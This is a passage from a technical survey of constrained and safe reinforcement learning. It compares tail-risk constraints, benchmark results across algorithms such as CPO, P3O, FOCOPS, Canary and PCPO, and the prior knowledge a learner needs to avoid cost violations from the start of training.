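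$$P(C \ge \mu + x) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2}, \qquad x > 0$$

Setting x to d − μ makes the left side the probability that an episode's cost reaches the budget. If the right side is at most α, so is that probability. Rearranging gives

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\alpha} - 1} \;\le\; d$$

The multiplier is 2 for α = 0.2, 3 for α = 0.1 and 7 for α = 0.02. A rule based only on the mean and standard deviation needs at least this multiplier to be valid for every distribution. The left side is also the highest possible CVaR for a distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The table applies both formulas to the short route.

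| α | True CVaR | Gaussian estimate | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 10.4 | 14 |
| 10% | 20 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| 2% | 20 | 16.5 | 44 |

The bound never understates the risk. It is exact for α = 0.1, because a cost that is usually zero and occasionally large is the worst case for the inequality. For α = 0.02, the bound is 44, more than twice the maximum cost of a delivery.

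The Cantelli condition can be much stricter than necessary. If costs were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3, a budget of 25 and α = 0.02 would allow a mean of up to 18.8, but the condition requires a mean of 4 or less.

The Cantelli estimate draws on every episode with any cost, not just the worst ones. When most episodes incur some cost, its relative variance does not grow as α shrinks. Tangri and Calliess tested this on a small grid with icy tiles. As α fell, relative variance rose for the estimates based on CVaR and on the share of episodes over the limit, but stayed flat for the Cantelli estimate.

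The advantage shrinks when most episodes have zero cost. With one collision in 1,000 deliveries and no other cost, the Cantelli estimate also depends on rare events. Adding frequent small costs does not solve this if the large ones remain rare. Suppose one delivery in 1,000 has an accident that costs 1,000, and every other delivery costs 1. A batch of 100 deliveries contains no accident 90% of the time, and the measured spread is then zero. The proof treats the heaviness of the tail as a fixed constant, but in this example that constant is about 1,000, so the estimate would need a very large batch.

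### Thirty seeds on three tasks

Tangri and Calliess built the Cantelli condition into CPO and call the result Canary. The difficulty is that variance depends on the square of an episode's total cost, whereas a critic learns from costs that arrive step by step. Canary solves this with a running total y. When a step adds cost c, the squared total rises by

$$(y+c)^2 - y^2 = c^2 + 2yc$$

so the algorithm can charge that amount to the step. If the total so far is 3 and the step costs 2, the charge is 16, and the squared total rises from 9 to 25. Each update then maximises reward subject to two constraints, one on the Cantelli condition and one that keeps mean cost within the limit. If no nearby policy can meet both, the update reduces cost instead, starting with the mean.

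Like CPO, Canary has a proven limit on how far an update can overshoot, but that limit grows without bound as the discount factor for cost approaches 1. The experiments used undiscounted costs, for which the theorem gives no finite limit, so the case for Canary depends on the experimental results.

The goal in all three tasks was for at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit. The table shows the share that exceeded it in the second half of training, with the percentage of safe seeds in brackets. CVaR-CPO is a version of CPO with a distributional cost critic. Here, CPO directly constrains the share of episodes that exceed the limit, and CPPO constrains the CVaR of cost instead of return.

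| Method | Battery-limited walking | Navigation | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% (0%) | 51.2% (0%) | 30.8% (0%) |
| CPO | 3.0% (0%) | 6.0% (0%) | 4.1% (7%) |
| CPPO | 4.8% (3%) | 4.5% (47%) | 35.4% (0%) |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% (0%) | 1.5% (87%) | 2.0% (53%) |
| Canary | 0.2% (100%) | 1.1% (87%) | 1.6% (87%) |

In theory, a CVaR constraint with α = 0.02 is stricter than the 2% target. But CVaR-CPO missed the target in all 30 walking runs, where it also exceeded the limit more often than plain CPO. The failure must therefore come from the estimates or the updates.

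CPPO had the worst result on the icy grid, slightly worse than using no constraint. Tangri and Calliess tried 12 combinations of settings, and in every one between 32% and 37% of episodes exceeded the limit, even when λ reached its maximum. On the walking task, a stronger response to violations helped at first, but the share of episodes over the limit never fell below about twice the target. Beyond a certain strength, training became unstable and the reward collapsed. CPPO was the only method they tuned, so tuning did not give Canary an advantage in the comparison.

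Canary was the most reliable method on two tasks and tied with CVaR-CPO on navigation. Its average on the icy grid was 1.6%, but the spread across seeds was roughly 4 percentage points, which suggests that some of the four unsafe seeds were far over the target. CVaR-CPO failed more often there, but its spread was only about 1 point.

Safety cost a great deal of reward:

| Method | Walking return | Navigation return | Icy grid return |
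|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1,321 | 69.0 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 203 | 12.1 | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 48 | 7.3 | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 123 | 6.4 | 0.93 |
| Canary | 81 | 4.0 | 0.67 |

On the icy grid, 87% of Canary's seeds were safe, compared with 53% of CVaR-CPO's, but its return was more than a quarter lower. On the walking task, Canary had a tenth of the violations that the target allows. Some of the lost reward was therefore unnecessary, at least for a designer who would accept a 2% violation rate.

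Canary did not fully meet its own condition on the walking and navigation tasks. For α = 0.02, the limit has to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean, but it was typically 6.1 and 5.0, respectively. The policies still met the 2% target because real costs were less extreme than the inequality's worst case. This supports using the bound as a practical rule, but the inequality did not guarantee Canary's safety on these tasks, which was only shown empirically.

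Tangri and Calliess also varied α for Canary on the icy grid, with a looser cost limit and 500 seeds. The share of episodes over the limit settled at between a quarter and a half of each target. Violations initially fell from 30% of episodes to 10% in about 20,000 steps at every setting, so a stricter target did not slow learning, as it might have with a noisier estimate.

### A tail constraint or a stricter budget?

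A designer who wants fewer bad episodes could lower the budget on mean cost. Because cost is never negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by α, so keeping the mean within αd keeps CVaR within d. With d = 25 and α = 0.5, a mean budget of 12.5 is enough.

If at least a fraction 1 − α of episodes have zero cost, the two constraints are identical, because all the cost falls in the worst fraction α. For example, with α = 0.2, the short route's CVaR of 10 is five times its mean of 2, so a limit on its CVaR is equivalent to a limit one-fifth as large on its mean.

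A CVaR budget of 25 and a mean budget of 12.5 differ when cost is spread more evenly. A robot with a cost of 20 in every episode has a CVaR of 20, so it meets the CVaR budget but fails the mean budget. The mean budget would make this robot give up reward for no gain in the tail. Unlike a CVaR constraint, a mean budget also cannot distinguish steady small costs from rare large ones.

To show that a CVaR constraint has this advantage in practice, an experiment has to separate the shape of the cost distribution from its average. Keswani and colleagues varied α between 0.2 and 1, where 1 means an ordinary constraint on the mean. They measured safety by average cost, which fell as α fell, without much loss of reward. At α = 1, average cost was often near or above the budget. But a Lagrangian method with a lower budget would also reduce average cost, so the result does not show that constraining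 the tail caused the improvement. Their comparison on ten tasks has the same problem. Limiting the mean cost of the worse half of episodes to 25 is stricter than limiting the mean of all episodes to 25, so one would expect it to lower mean costs.

Gao and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. EVO's update adds the fitted margin to the mean cost, so each update works like CPO with a budget lowered by that amount. When they replaced the fitted margin with a constant, the agent still met the constraint but earned less reward. This suggests that a fixed, stricter budget can be just as safe on average, and that fitting the tail helps mainly by avoiding unnecessary caution. However, a smaller constant might have recovered some of the reward, and they again measured safety by mean cost.

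Tangri and Calliess measured the tail directly, but the version of CPO in their comparison constrains the share of episodes over the limit rather than the mean cost. Their results show that a steadier estimate with a large margin works better than a noisy estimate of the right quantity. The results don't show whether CPO with a much lower budget on mean cost would have done as well as Canary.

A cleaner test would be to lower the budget of an ordinary Lagrangian method until its mean cost matched that of a CVaR-trained policy, and then compare the two policies' worst episodes and returns. They should hardly differ on tasks where most episodes incur no cost. A CVaR constraint could help more on a task like battery-limited walking, where every episode uses some power, but CVaR-CPO had no safe seeds on that task.

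## What do benchmark comparisons show about violations during and after training?

With a budget of 25, most constrained algorithms finish training with a mean cost near or below the limit, but many exceed it earlier in training. With a budget of zero, the same algorithms often keep exceeding the limit or stop doing the task. Rankings also change between sets of tasks, and none of the six comparisons below includes a Lyapunov or CVaR method.

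### Eight algorithms on CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues published the largest comparison in 2026, alongside CRAX. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A ball-shaped robot reaches goals, drives in circles or pushes a block. A humanoid runs within a speed limit or beneath a low ceiling, and other robots must place their feet carefully, keep some feet off the ground or reach past obstacles. Each algorithm trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds.

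Two of the eight algorithms are plain PPO and PPO with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost. Two more use the Lagrangian method, with and without PID control, and one follows *Saute RL* in adding the remaining budget to the state. The other three need a short introduction:

- P3O (penalised PPO) penalises only the cost above the budget. In CRAX, the penalty weight grows by 10% at each update while the policy is over budget.
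- FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimisation in policy space) works out the best permitted new policy without regard to what the network can represent, then moves the network towards it.
- CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation) switches between raising reward and cutting cost, much like the Backtrack rule of Sikchi and colleagues.

The table counts results over the 24 combinations of task and level. A win is the highest reward among policies with a mean cost below 25. The third column is calculated from the published costs and allows 10% over the budget.

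| Algorithm | Mean cost below 25 | Mean cost at most 27.5 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 2 |
| PPO with PID control | 19 | 24 | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 22 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 | 3 |

When the last three algorithms and PID control exceeded the limit, they usually did so by a small amount. CRPO exceeded it ten times, seven of them by 1.3 or less. The fixed penalty and Sauté exceeded it by much more. On the easiest block-pushing task, for example, their mean costs were 151 and 244.

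Some wins are also weak evidence of good performance. At the hardest level of the reaching task, FOCOPS won with a reward of 125 only because CRPO, which earned 140, was ruled out by a cost that rounds to 25.0. P3O won the hardest foot-lifting task with a reward of 0.1, so no algorithm learned to do that task safely.

The amount of reward given up for safety varied widely. PPO-Lagrangian earned 6% less than unconstrained PPO on the easiest goal task and 55% less on the easiest humanoid speed task. It lost more reward when Tomilin and colleagues tightened its constraint limit from 25 to 15 than it gained when they loosened the limit to 35. However, unconstrained PPO is an unreliable baseline. At the second level of the goal task, it earned a reward of 30, while FOCOPS earned 73 and stayed within the limit. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable reward, so PPO's reward must have been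 far below the best achievable.

### Violations on the way to a safe policy

Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training, for four algorithms at the easiest level. P3O learned fastest on average. Its reward over all of training averaged 59% of the best final reward on each task, compared with 51% for PPO-Lagrangian and 48% for PID control. P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except driving in circles. This may be partly because its penalty weight starts at 0.01 and needs 49 increases to pass 1.

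The humanoid speed task is the clearest example of how final results can omit violations during training. PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and P3O all finished within the budget, at mean costs of 12, 14 and 19, but all three had exceeded it during training. P3O's excess averaged more than the full budget. FOCOPS never exceeded the budget, because it hardly learned to run and so stayed under the speed limit. Its final reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. CRPO and Sauté, which were not included in the measurement of training violations, finished over the budget, at costs of 29 and 481.

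PID control had fewer violations than the plain Lagrangian method on every task where either had any. This supports PID control more clearly than the mixed results from earlier studies did. The two methods differed much less at the end of training.

The task also determines when violations happen. No algorithm exceeded the budget on the low-ceiling task or the careful-stepping task, where even plain PPO finished within it at this level. All four algorithms noticeably exceeded it on the block-pushing and circle-driving tasks, where the agent must first learn which behaviour is unsafe.

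Training first for reward and adding the constraint later did not reliably bring policies within the constraint limit. On the hardest reaching task, every constrained algorithm tested except FOCOPS stayed over the limit after starting from an unconstrained policy. Learning from camera images also made the limit harder to meet, and on five of the eight tasks no algorithm, constrained or not, learned a useful policy from images.

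### How much do the settings matter?

Tomilin and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, with three seeds each. For PPO-Lagrangian, PID control and FOCOPS, mean cost hardly changed, but reward changed a great deal. On the goal and pushing tasks, mean cost stayed within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one configuration.

The most striking case is PPO's clip, the width of the band within which an update may usefully move the action probabilities. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 on the easiest pushing task had this effect:

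| Algorithm | Reward with clip 0.3 | Reward with clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 81 |
| PPO with PID control | 31 | 81 |
| P3O | 34 | 82 |

FOCOPS does not use this clip and earned about 50 in the same test. It easily beat the other three on this task in the main comparison, which used the wider clip. Its lead therefore came from a general PPO setting, not from a better way of handling constraints.

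Sauté's settings may also have hurt its results, which depend on a discount factor for the remaining budget. On the goal task, none of the three values produced a policy that was both safe and useful. Values of 0.95 and 0.99 gave costs of 100 and 94, while 0.999 gave a cost of 0.2 and a reward slightly below zero.

### What did the older suites find?

CRAX leaves out CPO, the method older comparisons tested most often. Ray and colleagues found in 2019 that Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO met the limit in Safety Gym more reliably than CPO, even though CPO checks the constraint at every update. In Sikchi and colleagues' tests, CPO also exceeded the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian on the basic goal task. In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) tested both methods on six Safety Gym tasks. CPO finished well over the limit on all six, while PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to it.

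Ji and colleagues developed a library of algorithms, SafePO, alongside Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym. Many later papers take their baselines from SafePO or the related OmniSafe library. Shared code makes results easier to compare, but the default settings may not suit a new task.

Tomilin and colleagues checked their software, CRAX, against Safety-Gymnasium by training PPO-Lagrangian on the four-legged robot's speed task in both, with ten seeds. In both, the reward approached 3,000 and the cost oscillated around 25. But the CRAX version overshot less and reached its final reward after about 1.0 million steps, compared with 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The physics engines and PPO implementations differed, so even on nearly the same task, the same algorithm can violate constraints differently during training.

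### Factories and power grids

Results from robots may not carry over to other kinds of constraint. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. They include managing stock, switching power generators on and off, running batteries on a grid, maintaining compressors and blending raw materials. Most are deterministic, so an optimisation program can calculate the highest reward possible without violating any constraint.

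The study covered eight algorithms from OmniSafe, with a cost budget of 25 and ten evaluation episodes. A gap between an algorithm's final training results and its evaluation results counted as significant if it exceeded both 100 in absolute terms and 30% in relative terms. For cost, that means a gap of more than four times the budget. The table covers the eight problems in the main comparison, including a version of the maintenance problem with random breakdowns.

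| Algorithm | Problems where it met the budget | Problems with a significant gap in cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 0 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| CRPO | 3 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 |
| P3O | 3 | 4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 |
| SAC with PID control | 1 | 1 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 1 | 0 |

No algorithm met the budget on more than five of the eight problems. On five problems, at least one algorithm met it while earning a reward within 35% of the optimum. None did so on blending or the two factory scheduling problems. In these problems, a small change in an action can make a plan infeasible, for example because a machine is still in use, so reinforcement learning's gradual updates become unstable.

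Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the gaps for the SAC methods to their reuse of old experience, which may no longer match the current policy. They attribute the gaps for P3O to a penalty that adjusts too slowly, and suggest that any gaps for FOCOPS and CPO mainly reflect cautious updates that limit reward. But all three of the gaps they list for FOCOPS are in cost, which does not fit that explanation. The average cost at the end of training can be a poor predictor of the policy's cost in use.

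Cost also has a different meaning here. In the scheduling problems, the simulator corrects an impossible batch size before carrying it out, much as a safety filter would, and adds the size of the correction to the cost. Part of the cost therefore comes from impossible batch sizes that the agent proposed but the simulator never carried out.

### Setting the limit to zero

The algorithms differ more when the cost limit is zero. *SB-TRPO* compared its method with ten others on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 20 million steps each. The baselines came from SafePO and used its default settings. The comparison covers policies at the end of training and does not include violations during training.

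CPO has trouble with a cost limit of zero because, while any cost remains, it mostly follows its recovery rule and ignores reward. Suppose a robot can earn reward only in a storeroom, where one action is safe and another breaks something. At first the robot chooses between them at random, so entering the room raises expected cost. CPO makes the robot less likely to enter and never reverses this, even though the robot could have learned to act safely inside.

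SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within the permitted distance from the old policy. It mixes the step that most improves reward, Δᵣ, with the step that most reduces cost, Δ_c:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c$$

The method chooses the smallest μ that achieves the required reduction. Suppose the reward step would add 2 to expected cost and the cost step would remove 4. With β = 0.75, the update must remove three quarters of that 4, which is 3, so μ = 5/6. The remaining sixth of the step goes towards reward. With β = 1, the idealised update is the same as CPO's.

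In tasks with a finite number of states, the idealised method provably approaches the lowest achievable cost and, for β below 1, the best reward at that cost. The neural-network version guarantees only small local improvements, and only if the gradients are exact. The table shows six of the methods on the harder goal task with the simplest robot.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes without any violation |
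|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9 | 86% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| P3O | 0.1 | 36 | 64% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

CPO was the safest of these six but earned a negative reward, so it failed at the task. SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better, but nearly a third of its episodes still included a violation, and those episodes averaged about 56 units of cost. A policy with a mean cost of 18 would pass an ordinary test with a cost budget of 25, even though the stated aim was no violations.

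SB-TRPO's advantage over CPO depended on the task. When a small car drove in circles, both methods were safe in 99% of episodes, and SB-TRPO earned a reward of 7.5 compared with CPO's 1.0. On the hopping robot's speed task, both were safe in every episode, and CPO earned slightly more reward.

*SB-TRPO* reports that its method always had the best safety or the best reward, but it compares safety only among methods with a positive average reward from violation-free episodes, and reward only among methods that are safe in at least half of their episodes. These rules sensibly exclude agents that do nothing useful, but they favour methods that compromise between safety and reward. The baselines were also at a disadvantage because a Lagrangian penalty weight can never fall when the limit is zero, so its starting value matters much more than usual. Raising the baselines' limit to 15 did not solve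 this, since it made them less safe and increased their reward only modestly.

### Acting before cost reaches the limit

An ordinary Lagrangian weight rises only after cost exceeds the limit. Three recent methods instead change the reward or the training objective as cost approaches the limit.

Zhang and Guo's method, SMPO, multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the episode's expected total cost C, meaning the cost so far plus a critic's estimate of what is still to come:

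$$f(C) = \frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\left(1 - b^{\,C-d}\right)$$

With their settings of b = 3 and d = 25, the weight is almost exactly 1 at a total of 20, 0.67 at 24, zero at 25 and −8 at 27, so the agent keeps nearly all its reward until the last few units of budget. But a negative weight penalizes only actions with a positive reward. An agent that expects a total of 27 and moves away from the goal receives a reward of +0.8 instead of −0.1, whether or not that move is safer.

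On the six Safety Gym tasks, SMPO's cost finished close to the limit. SMPO earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian at a similar level of safety. CPO earned more than SMPO on two tasks, but only by exceeding the limit. SMPO mainly improved reward and was not designed to prevent early violations. Zhang and Guo started the limit at 50 and lowered it to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps. Without this looser initial limit, the agent sometimes failed to learn an effective policy on the harder goal task. They used three runs per method, and one baseline was an algorithm for learning from stored data that they had adapted for live training.

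Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, modify P3O so that the agent gains something for staying below the limit. If x is the estimated cost minus the budget, their method, IP3O, adds η times this term to the loss that training minimises:

$$\begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0\\[2pt] \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x < 0\end{cases}$$

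Below the budget, the term is negative and acts as a bonus. This bonus levels off at α, so the agent gains little by becoming far safer than necessary. The slope is the same on both sides of the budget, so the pressure on the policy does not change abruptly there.

The bonus still reduces reward. For the delivery robot with a budget of 1.5, η = 3 and α = 0.5, the best policy has a mean cost of about 1.3 and earns a reward of 8.6 instead of 9. Hazra and colleagues state that a large enough η leads to a solution of the original constrained problem, but in this example that holds only when η is exactly 2. A larger η leaves part of the budget unused.

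In tests by Hazra and colleagues on three groups of tasks, IP3O had the lowest violations overall on the speed-limit tasks and the Bullet Safety Gym suite, though it gave up some reward in Bullet Safety Gym. On the speed tasks, FOCOPS earned more reward than IP3O with two of the robots but exceeded the limit. On the third group, Safety Gymnasium navigation, IP3O earned good rewards but often violated the constraint. Hazra and colleagues set α to 0.1 for navigation, compared with 0.5 and 1.0 for the other groups, and found that lowering α on the speed tasks raised both reward and violations. They chose α separately for each group, whereas the baselines used default settings that may not have been tuned as closely.

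The strongest claims about training come from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. Their method, PCPO, adds a barrier whose effective penalty weight rises as expected cost approaches the budget:

$$\text{weight} = \min\left(\tau,\ \frac{1}{\tau \times \text{unused budget}}\right)$$

Once the policy is over budget, the weight stays at τ. With τ = 5, the weight is 0.02 when 10 units of budget remain, 0.2 when 1 remains, and 2 when 0.1 remains. LBPO, the Lyapunov barrier method of Sikchi and colleagues, also increases its penalty before the budget runs out.

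PCPO adds a second term, an intrinsic reward (a bonus the algorithm generates itself) for exploring near the limit. The bonus is larger for actions that strongly affect cost. Yang and colleagues describe it as encouraging safe behaviour, but their formula uses the absolute size of the effect. An action that greatly raises cost can therefore earn as much as one that greatly lowers it, so any safety benefit has to come from the barrier.

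Each robot's cost limit was half the cost of an unconstrained agent, and the experiments used six seeds. The table shows mean cost, with return in brackets. IPO is an earlier barrier method.

| Robot | Limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | IPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259 (1,307) | 254 (1,152) | 247 (1,096) | 239 (1,342) |
| Walker | 333 | 295 (2,785) | 386 (3,084) | 344 (3,138) | 313 (3,572) |
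| Ant | 465 | 467 (3,444) | 443 (3,388) | 505 (3,966) | 449 (3,752) |
| Half-cheetah | 450 | 515 (3,303) | 518 (3,111) | 476 (3,835) | 432 (3,747) |

PCPO met all four limits with little loss of reward. IPO earned only 6% more on the ant and 2% more on the half-cheetah, and it exceeded the limit on both. On two further tasks, in which robots drove in circles inside a boundary, PCPO's average cost stayed below the limit throughout training. PCPO is therefore the only one of the three methods with reported evidence of safety both during training and at the end.

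However, the tests were relatively favourable to a barrier. The limits on the speed tasks were 10 to 19 times the usual 25. A robot that cannot yet run rarely breaks a speed limit, so its cost can approach the budget from below, where the barrier works best. By contrast, an untrained agent among scattered hazards may start over budget. Yang and colleagues also state that, from any starting policy, PCPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods in total violations grows without bound as training continues. This cannot be true in general, because PCPO cannot have fewer violations than a Lagrangian agent that never violates the constraint.

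### Do the rankings carry over?

P3O had the most wins in CRAX, but it was never the best method in SafeOR-Gym and earned almost no reward on the goal task with a limit of zero. The humanoid trained with FOCOPS barely learned to run in CRAX, yet three of the four robots trained with it in Yang and colleagues' tests ran too fast. TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall in SafeOR-Gym but was not tested in CRAX. Training length also ranged from 10 million steps in the SMPO tests to 500 million in CRAX.

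Simple Lagrangian methods are hard to beat on final mean cost when the budget is positive, which is the most consistent result across the comparisons. It deserves more weight than the claims for new methods because CRAX and SafeOR-Gym were not written to promote a new algorithm. In the other four comparisons, the researchers who invented one method also ran the methods it was compared with, often with default settings and three to six seeds.

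None of the six comparisons includes Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov methods, LBPO, or any method with a CVaR constraint, such as WCSAC. *SB-TRPO* lists a method called CPPO-PID, but this is a Lagrangian method with PID control, not the CVaR method CPPO. *SB-TRPO* cites Chow and colleagues' 2018 work among approaches that typically need a model, and treats these approaches as complementary to its own.

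Five of the six comparisons measure safety mainly by mean cost, which can hide rare disastrous episodes. Only *SB-TRPO* reports the share of episodes without a violation, but this does not measure how bad the worst episodes were. Adding CVaR methods to these benchmarks would therefore not be enough without also measuring the severity of the worst episodes.

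## What must a learner know in advance to avoid violations from the start?

An agent can avoid violations from its first step only if it already knows a safe way to act. To learn anything new, it also needs a way to judge how far it can depart from that behaviour. Designers can supply this knowledge as ready-made controllers, a safe starting policy, a model with bounded errors, or a description of the states to avoid. Each supports a different guarantee, which fails if the knowledge is wrong.

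### Why a penalty comes too late

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable, because it learns from a penalty only after incurring it.

Without prior knowledge of which actions are safe, no algorithm can guarantee that its first choice will be safe. Suppose a robot must choose between two identical doors, one of which opens onto a stairwell. If it tries the left door first with probability q, it falls with probability q when the stairwell is on the left and 1 − q when it is on the right, so the chance of falling is at least 50% in one of the two cases. With ten doors and only one safe one, the chance is at least 90% for some arrangement. A larger penalty, a CVaR objective or a Lyapunov constraint doesn't change these bounds, because the robot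 has no data about the doors before its first choice.

Theoretical work on safe exploration usually starts from the premise that a learner needs some prior knowledge of the system to avoid violations from the start. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states that an agent without any such knowledge cannot ensure zero violations with high probability. *DOPE* (2021) explains that whether a policy is safe depends on how the environment responds to actions, which the agent has yet to learn. Yang (2023) defends the same claim as a thesis proposition in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

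### Smooth costs, warnings and simulators

Unlike the doors, many real dangers give some clue before the learner reaches them. Suppose a robot can measure its margin of safety, and the designer knows that this margin changes by at most 4 units per metre. If the robot measures a margin of 2, everything within half a metre must be safe. The robot can then move to the edge of that area, measure again and extend the safe area.

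To avoid violations from the start, a learner needs a safe starting point, a known limit on how quickly safety changes between nearby states, and a graded measure of safety. A cost that is only 0 or 1, as in Safety Gym, does not show how close the learner is to a violation. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also objects that nearby states may not be similarly safe. For example, a point on a loading platform may be safe while a point a few centimetres away, just beyond the edge, is not.

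Warnings help in a similar way. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MASE, an algorithm that estimates its own uncertainty and penalises the agent before a violation occurs. But MASE assumes that the agent can call for an emergency stop, in which a person intervenes. A warning is useful only if someone knows in advance what it means and can still prevent the harm.

A learner can also gain this knowledge by practising in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) has the agent practise first on a source task that gives no reward and only signals what is dangerous. In the real task, the agent matches each state to one from the source task and takes the action its practised policy would take there. Both tasks must have the same actions. *Safeguarded Progress* notes that training in simulation suits only systems that can be simulated accurately.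 For example, a robot will brake too late if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

The argument about the doors does not apply in any of the three cases, because the agent already knows a rate of change, knows what a warning means or has a simulator.

### Controllers and policies that are already safe

The strongest form of prior knowledge is a set of controllers that are safe in any combination. Kushwaha and Biron identify Perkins and Barto's 2002 work as the first to combine Lyapunov functions with reinforcement learning. Perkins and Barto used Lyapunov functions to design several control laws for a pendulum, and the agent learned only when to switch between them. Every switching rule was safe, including the poor ones the agent used early in training, and the agent also learned faster.

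Such a guarantee is easy to see when all the control laws lower the same function V. If one law cuts V by at least 5% per step and another by at least 20%, any sequence of the two brings V to at most 8% of its starting value after 50 steps. V never exceeds its starting value, so the agent cannot reach dangerous states where V is higher than that, though it can still reach ones where V is lower, as in the flower-bed example. The agent also cannot do better than the best combination of the laws it was given, and designing those laws takes a good model of the system.

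A single safe policy is easier to obtain, and the agent can fall back on it. *DOPE* and Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method both assume one. Suppose the delivery robot knows only that the long route costs 1 and that no delivery can cost more than 20. If it takes the short route on a fraction p of its deliveries, the mean cost is at most 1 + 19p. With a budget of 1.5, it can safely set p to 2.6%, or about one delivery in 38, so ten trials of the short route would take about 380 deliveries. The mean cost stays within the budget, but a trial may still end in a collision.

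*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity* suggests obtaining the starting policy by imitating an expert, or by training on cost alone until expected cost falls below the limit. Outside a simulator, the second method still leads to violations while the starting policy is being trained.

Berkenkamp and colleagues showed in 2017 how an agent can expand outwards from a safe policy. Their method relies on the policy's region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy brings the system back to its goal. A controller that balances a pole might recover from a lean of 20 degrees but not from one of 60. As Kushwaha and Biron describe it, the method estimates this region from a learned model and treats the states inside it as safe:

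1. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of error with each prediction, to the system's observed behaviour.
2. On a grid of states, check whether V falls even at the unfavourable end of that range.
3. Find the largest value c for which every grid state with V ≤ c passes the check. These states form the estimated region.
4. Improve the policy subject to this constraint, update the model with new data and repeat.

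Because the check covers only grid points, it includes a margin for the states between them:

$$\text{upper bound on } V(x') - V(x) \;<\; -\,\tau\,\big[L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_V\big]$$

Here τ is the grid spacing, and the L terms limit how sharply V, the system's behaviour and the policy can change. With L_V = 2, the other two limits equal to 1, and τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.06. A state where V = 1 passes if the model predicts that V will be 0.85 ± 0.05 at the next step, since V then falls by at least 0.10. It fails if the prediction is 0.85 ± 0.12, since V might then fall by only 0.03. As the model improves, the error ranges shrink and the region can grow.

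The method therefore assumes smoothness, valid error ranges and a safe initial policy. Kushwaha and Biron consider the need for a safe initial policy a drawback. Another drawback is the grid, which grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum, which has two state variables, has 10,000 grid states, and a cart-pole, which has four, has 100 million.

### A learned model with a penalty for doubt

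Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, try to manage with less prior knowledge. Their method, CAP, learns a model of the environment and plans with it, but adds to the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + w\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le d$$

Here u measures the model's uncertainty and w sets how cautious the learner is. For tasks with a finite number of states, there is a proof that with a large enough penalty, every policy that meets this constraint during training also meets the real one, with probability 1 − δ. The proof covers errors in predicting the next state but treats the cost of each state and action as known.

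This is consistent with the argument about the doors. With no data, the penalty is unlimited and no policy passes, so the guarantee does not cover the random policy that CAP uses to collect its first data.

The proven penalty is also very large. The proof requires u to be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8n}\,\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

for an action taken n times in a state, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and K is the number of training episodes. For 64 states, four actions, 30 episodes and δ = 0.05, this is 1.03 after 100 visits. It is meant to bound the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, which cannot exceed 1 anyway. The bound becomes useful only after thousands of visits to each state and action.

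Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty may leave no policy that satisfies the constraint. In practice, they use w/√n as the penalty and adjust w after each episode, raising it if the real cost exceeded the limit and lowering it otherwise. The proof no longer applies to this version, and the adjustment, like that of a Lagrangian weight, responds to violations only after they happen.

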